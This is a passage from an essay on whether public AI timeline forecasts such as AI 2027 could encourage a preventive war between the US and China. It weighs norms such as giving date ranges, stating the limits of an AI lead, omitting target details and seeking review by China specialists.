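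The simplest norm would be to give a range of dates. Spreading the probability over many years would weaken the case for attacking now, as in the bargaining example. A range helps much less if all its dates are near. The AI Futures Project forecaster who thought the group's model was too confident still gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If the chance is the same every year, it is about 23% a year, slightly above the example's invented break-even point of 22%. An automated coder is not yet a military advantage, so the chance of a sudden shift in power would be lower. Ranges are also harder to remember and quote than single dates. AI Futures Project already publishes probabilities for different years, and Kreps gives a range of 15 to 30 years for full AGI, which looks long after the progress of 2026. In the same volume, Miles Brundage gives a single date, the end of 2027,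 by which AI will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

Forecasters could also publish predictions about what AI will be able to do separately from stories about how its owner will use it. A Chinese official reading a purely technical forecast would not read about an American president trying to crush China, and so would gain no new evidence of hostile intentions. But many authors write specifically to warn about misuse of power, which such a forecast would leave out, and a reader who already distrusts Washington will imagine the misuse anyway. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* combine technical predictions with a story, while AI Futures Project's timeline updates date technical milestones largely without the story in *AI 2027*.

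If forecasters think a lead would have limits, they should say what those limits are. They could, for example, include Fearon's reasons for doubting that AI could disarm a nuclear power. In the IAPS analysis of deterrence, Chinese sabotage depends on China expecting to lose nearly all its power. If a clear account of the limits lowered the probability that China expects this from Delaney's 70% to 50%, the chance of effective sabotage would fall from 42% to 30%. Stokes and Anthropic both describe limits of this kind. Aschenbrenner could not describe them to the same extent without abandoning his argument. A forecaster who played down a danger just to calm Beijing would mislead everyone else.

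A believable cooperative ending would give a rival some reason to wait, because peace would be worth more to it. But a deal offered only once America is sure to win, like Aschenbrenner's, may look to China much like surrender. In *AI 2027*, China proposes a pause, but the Americans race on. Strategy papers such as *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and Root's study of AGI strategy give cooperation a larger role. Authors who add a cooperative ending they consider very unlikely would make their forecast less accurate, so they should at least say how likely they think it is.

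Forecasters would lose little by leaving out details about targets. They can explain that concentrated computing power is vulnerable without naming a site or describing how to disable it. Military planners would still find the largest data centres, so the main benefit would be to avoid drawing attention to them. Companies and governments may need to discuss particular weaknesses to fix them, but they could do that privately. *AI 2027* describes where China's computing power is concentrated, and no forecasting group is known to have published a rule about such details.

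Specialists on China could read a draft and point out passages that Beijing would take as statements of American policy, such as the slogan "We win, they lose". Many people commented on *AI 2027*, but this kind of review might have improved its account of Beijing's plans. Review takes time, and specialists disagree. They also can't control headlines, as the coverage of Stokes's report showed. Authors could reduce that problem by publishing their own summary in Chinese with the main caveats at the top.

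Finally, experts could brief officials privately. RAND has run exercises about AGI with policymakers, though it also publishes what it learns from them. A rival might never hear of a private briefing, but the public couldn't check it for errors, and a leak could be worse than publication. Nixon thought the newspaper accounts of the Gaither Report were worse than publishing it would have been. Even if it stayed secret, a briefing in Washington could persuade American leaders that they have a monopoly on AGI worth fighting for, which Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely motive for a preventive war.
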